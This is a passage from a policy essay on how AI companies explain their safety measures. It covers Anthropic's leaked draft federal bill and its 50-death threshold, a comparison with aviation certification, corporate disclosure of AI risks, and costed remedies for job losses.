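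Amodei writes that AI may soon look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than this plan contains. He leaves those measures for later, so the plan is least specific about the danger of extinction.

The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade the companies' safety efforts for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling superintelligence. The institute is a campaign group, and it published these grades before the companies made their 2026 proposals. But the low marks for planning are consistent with Hubinger's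 admission that Anthropic has no plan.

### Fifty deaths

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

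Popular coverage focused mainly on the number. The headline of Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) presented the number as an allowance. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' complaint that technology firms would be able to "dictate acceptable body counts".

The phrase "free kills" misrepresents the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold did not absolve companies of liability. A company whose model killed 30 people could still face lawsuits. The threshold set when an emergency power would begin, much as a law might let a mayor order an evacuation once a flood threatens 50 homes.

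Cimino also said that the threshold came directly from California law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The number does come from California law, but California uses it for a different purpose. An Illinois bill that Anthropic supported has a similar threshold for reporting incidents (Fortune, April 2026).

| Text | Threshold | What it triggers |
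|---|---|---|
| California's transparency rules | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Developers must explain whether and how they manage such risks |
| Illinois bill SB 3261 | Death or serious injury of 50 or more people | Reports to lawmakers and the public |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | The government may ask a court to block the model |

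The threshold determines what a company must tell people in California and Illinois, while in Anthropic's draft it limits when the government can stop a model. Someone might accept 50 deaths as the threshold for requiring a company to describe a risk, but still want the government to intervene at five. Cimino's defence was accurate about where the number came from but did not address this difference. He did add that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

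The other conditions could matter more than the number. Under the draft, the government could not use this power against a model that was almost certain to kill 40 people and injure nobody else, unless it also threatened more than $1 billion in damage. It also could not use the power against a chatbot whose bad medical advice was likely to kill hundreds, because medical advice isn't one of the three causes. Politico noted that none of the incidents AI companies had disclosed that summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. The draft concerned future risk, so officials could still have argued that one of these incidents revealed a larger danger, but they would have had to convince a judge.

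Safety advocates had read the draft closely and objected mainly to its substance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks.

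To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Cimino called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, but he defended giving the courts a meaningful role because the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had reason to care about the courts' role, since a government order had led it to switch off two of its models in June. The draft would also override some state laws.

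A clearer explanation might have prevented the "free kills" headlines, but it would not have satisfied Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry". In June, Amodei had asked for evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects, and for models to meet "high standards of safety" before release. Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, so the draft may have been a compromise. Readers of Amodei's essay could still reasonably conclude that the company was asking for less in private than it had in public.

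### What airlines have that AI companies lack

Gioino thinks Amodei should learn from airlines, which keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make customers think of a crash. In the 1980s, during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats, Pan Am did advertise its security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

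Modern airlines don't need to say much about safety because other people vouch for them. Anyone can look up how many fatal accidents occur per million flights. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the airlines and the FAA, investigates American crashes. Manufacturers must also show the FAA that a new design meets the agency's standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. Airlines already had their advertising taboos in the 1930s, when flying was much more dangerous, and the taboos did nothing to prevent crashes.

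AI has the beginnings of an accident record, since some laws require developers to report serious incidents and companies disclose others voluntarily. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the attack on Hugging Face, and that the European rules also have important gaps. It mentions two further incidents that became public only later, one involving the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and the other an Australian government health portal in June. There is also no agreed way to measure the rate of AI incidents, as aviation does with accidents per million flights. Ten incidents might be a good record for a billion conversations but would be a terrible one for a thousand tasks on a power grid.

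An accident record could never settle whether AI will cause extinction, so people would have to rely on near misses instead. People in aviation also learn from near misses, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. People would learn more from such reports about AI if someone other than the developer checked them. Outsiders such as Britain's AI Security Institute test some models, but a developer usually investigates its own incident first and chooses how much to publish.

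The biggest gap is in certification. In March 2019 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by its own order, after two crashes killed 346 people. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge to stop a model. Mowshowitz argues that officials should be able to take a dangerous model down and argue about it afterwards. He acknowledges the government already did much the same with Fable 5, but thinks it did so badly. He would prefer a formal procedure under which the company could quickly go to court.

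In May 2026, Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* still listed auditor accreditation and mandatory outside evaluation as measures states might adopt. A Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Developers replace or alter their models so often that a certificate for one could soon be out of date, whereas aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

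Certification can also fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Evaluators paid by AI companies could face similar pressure, even if their fees don't depend on the result. If AI companies stopped talking about safety, as Gioino's comparison suggests they should, they would be copying the airlines' advertising without the institutions that make it acceptable.

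### What the largest companies disclose

Large companies in general, not just AI developers, tell the public little about AI's risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, looking for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. It found that 32 of the largest 100 acknowledged none of them, and estimated that the same was true of 62% of the largest 1,000.

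The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two mentioned misalignment. None of the 100 acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, though experts had rated it among the five most severe risks. The number of companies that mentioned a risk had no clear relationship to how severe experts thought it was.

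The researchers also found that 71 of the 100 companies reported at least one mitigation but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three described a precaution without naming any of them. Most of the others rarely connected a precaution to a particular risk, and without that connection a reader cannot judge whether the precaution is adequate.

Saeri and colleagues could not include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was publicly listed, and they collected their documents before the incidents of summer 2026. A mining company may have little reason to discuss misaligned AI, and a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The researchers want standard reports that match each risk to its mitigation, and cite the example of climate change. After Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European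 competitors. But emissions are much easier to measure than misalignment, so a similar rule might have less effect on AI.

### Who would pay for lost jobs

Only three of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might increase inequality or unemployment. Amodei has discussed both at length. In January 2026 he proposed a progressive tax, either on everyone or on the unusually large profits he expects AI companies to make. He told billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". According to Kahn, Amodei also said that Anthropic's co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars to charity.

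Amodei wants employers to find new work for people whose jobs AI disrupts. He suggests that rich companies might eventually keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He also hopes to steer Anthropic's customers towards using AI to do more with the same staff rather than to employ fewer people. But he concedes that any competitive AI company will have to serve customers who want to cut costs, and says only that steering customers this way "may buy us some time".

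His June essay adds specific policies, including training grants, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance. For permanent job losses, he suggests a basic income, paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's framework on job displacement but does not estimate the cost of any of these policies.

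Altman did put figures on a plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. It described a national fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land. Shareholders and landowners would bear the cost. He estimated that after a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year. Payments to the 250 million adults he assumed would total about $3.4 trillion a year.

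The table compares the main remedies. The costs for wage insurance and a basic income are simple illustrations, based on a $15,000 pay cut and about 267 million American adults.

| Remedy | Who would pay | Possible cost | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Taxpayers or employers | Varies with the course | Public schemes in many countries |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | $15 billion a year for each million people | A limited US scheme for older workers who lost jobs to trade, closed to newly laid-off workers in 2022 |
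| Incentives to keep staff | Taxpayers | More than $200 billion for the US pandemic version | A temporary tax credit during the pandemic |
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders and landowners, in Altman's plan | About $3.4 trillion a year | Alaska's fund, which pays residents from oil wealth |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains, in Amodei's plan | About $3.2 trillion a year | Trials, including one that Altman helped to fund |

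Most of these schemes had nothing to do with AI, though Altman backed his trial because he expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs. In 2025 Congress adopted a small version of the capital accounts Amodei mentions, which puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. These accounts won't help anyone looking for work now.

Wage insurance pays people some or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If a paralegal who earned $60,000 finds work at $45,000, full insurance would give her $15,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the American trade scheme helped people return to work and roughly paid for itself. But wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find another job. It is therefore useful if AI changes jobs, as Huang expects, but, like retraining, much less useful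 if AI can do almost everything that people can.

A basic income would reach people without work, but taxing AI companies could not yet pay for it. Anthropic's annual revenue was a little under $50 billion, judging by the valuation Senator Moreno cited in October. If the government took all of it and divided it among American adults, each would get less than $200 a year. A tax on profits would have raised even less. Kahn reported in January that most companies devoted to building AI models were losing a lot of money and that Anthropic expected to break even only by the end of 2028.

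Amodei answers that fast growth should create the tax base. If the economy grew by 10% a year, as in the future he described in 2025, it would be about 60% larger after five years. A basic income of $1,000 a month would then cost about a sixth of the extra output. But if AI became good enough to replace workers but not to produce such growth, people would need support when the government had little new money to pay for it.

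Altman's trial provides some evidence on a different worry, that people would stop working. Researchers gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced work by only about 1.3 hours a week. But the participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, so the trial can't show how people would cope if they had no prospect of a job. Amodei thinks purpose matters more than income in the end and says policy cannot directly provide it.

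### How much there is to explain

Developers could explain their existing safeguards against catastrophe better. Few people are likely to know what a safety framework is or read hundreds of pages of test results. Amodei often leaves out the most important step, the argument for why things would turn out well. In his November essay, he says people should not think of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because its makers' choices change the risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job.

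The argument may be missing because nobody has a convincing one yet. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not think people are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. They believe that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years. Because that is much longer than America's lead over China, they think it would take an international agreement. Amodei is more hopeful about what domestic measures can achieve.

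The lack of a remedy for extinction risk is therefore a bigger problem than poor explanation. Developers giving an honest account would say that tests catch some failures, that companies can revise their promises, and that the underlying problem remains unsolved. Messages about danger tend to work better when they offer a remedy, so developers have a reason to present these partial safeguards as a complete one. Doing so would reduce the fear of people who believed them without making those people safer.

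Poor explanation accounts for more of the difficulty with jobs. Wage insurance and public wealth funds have worked on a limited scale, and Altman published a costed plan five years before he said the industry had failed to explain its remedies. But explaining the options would not settle which to choose. Amodei accepts that the best policy depends on what kind of job losses AI causes, and only governments can enact most of his list. A company can explain wage insurance to a paralegal, but it can't promise that she will get any. She would more easily trust a commitment that the company can keep by itself, such as Anthropic's pledge to cover electricity rate increases caused by its data centres.
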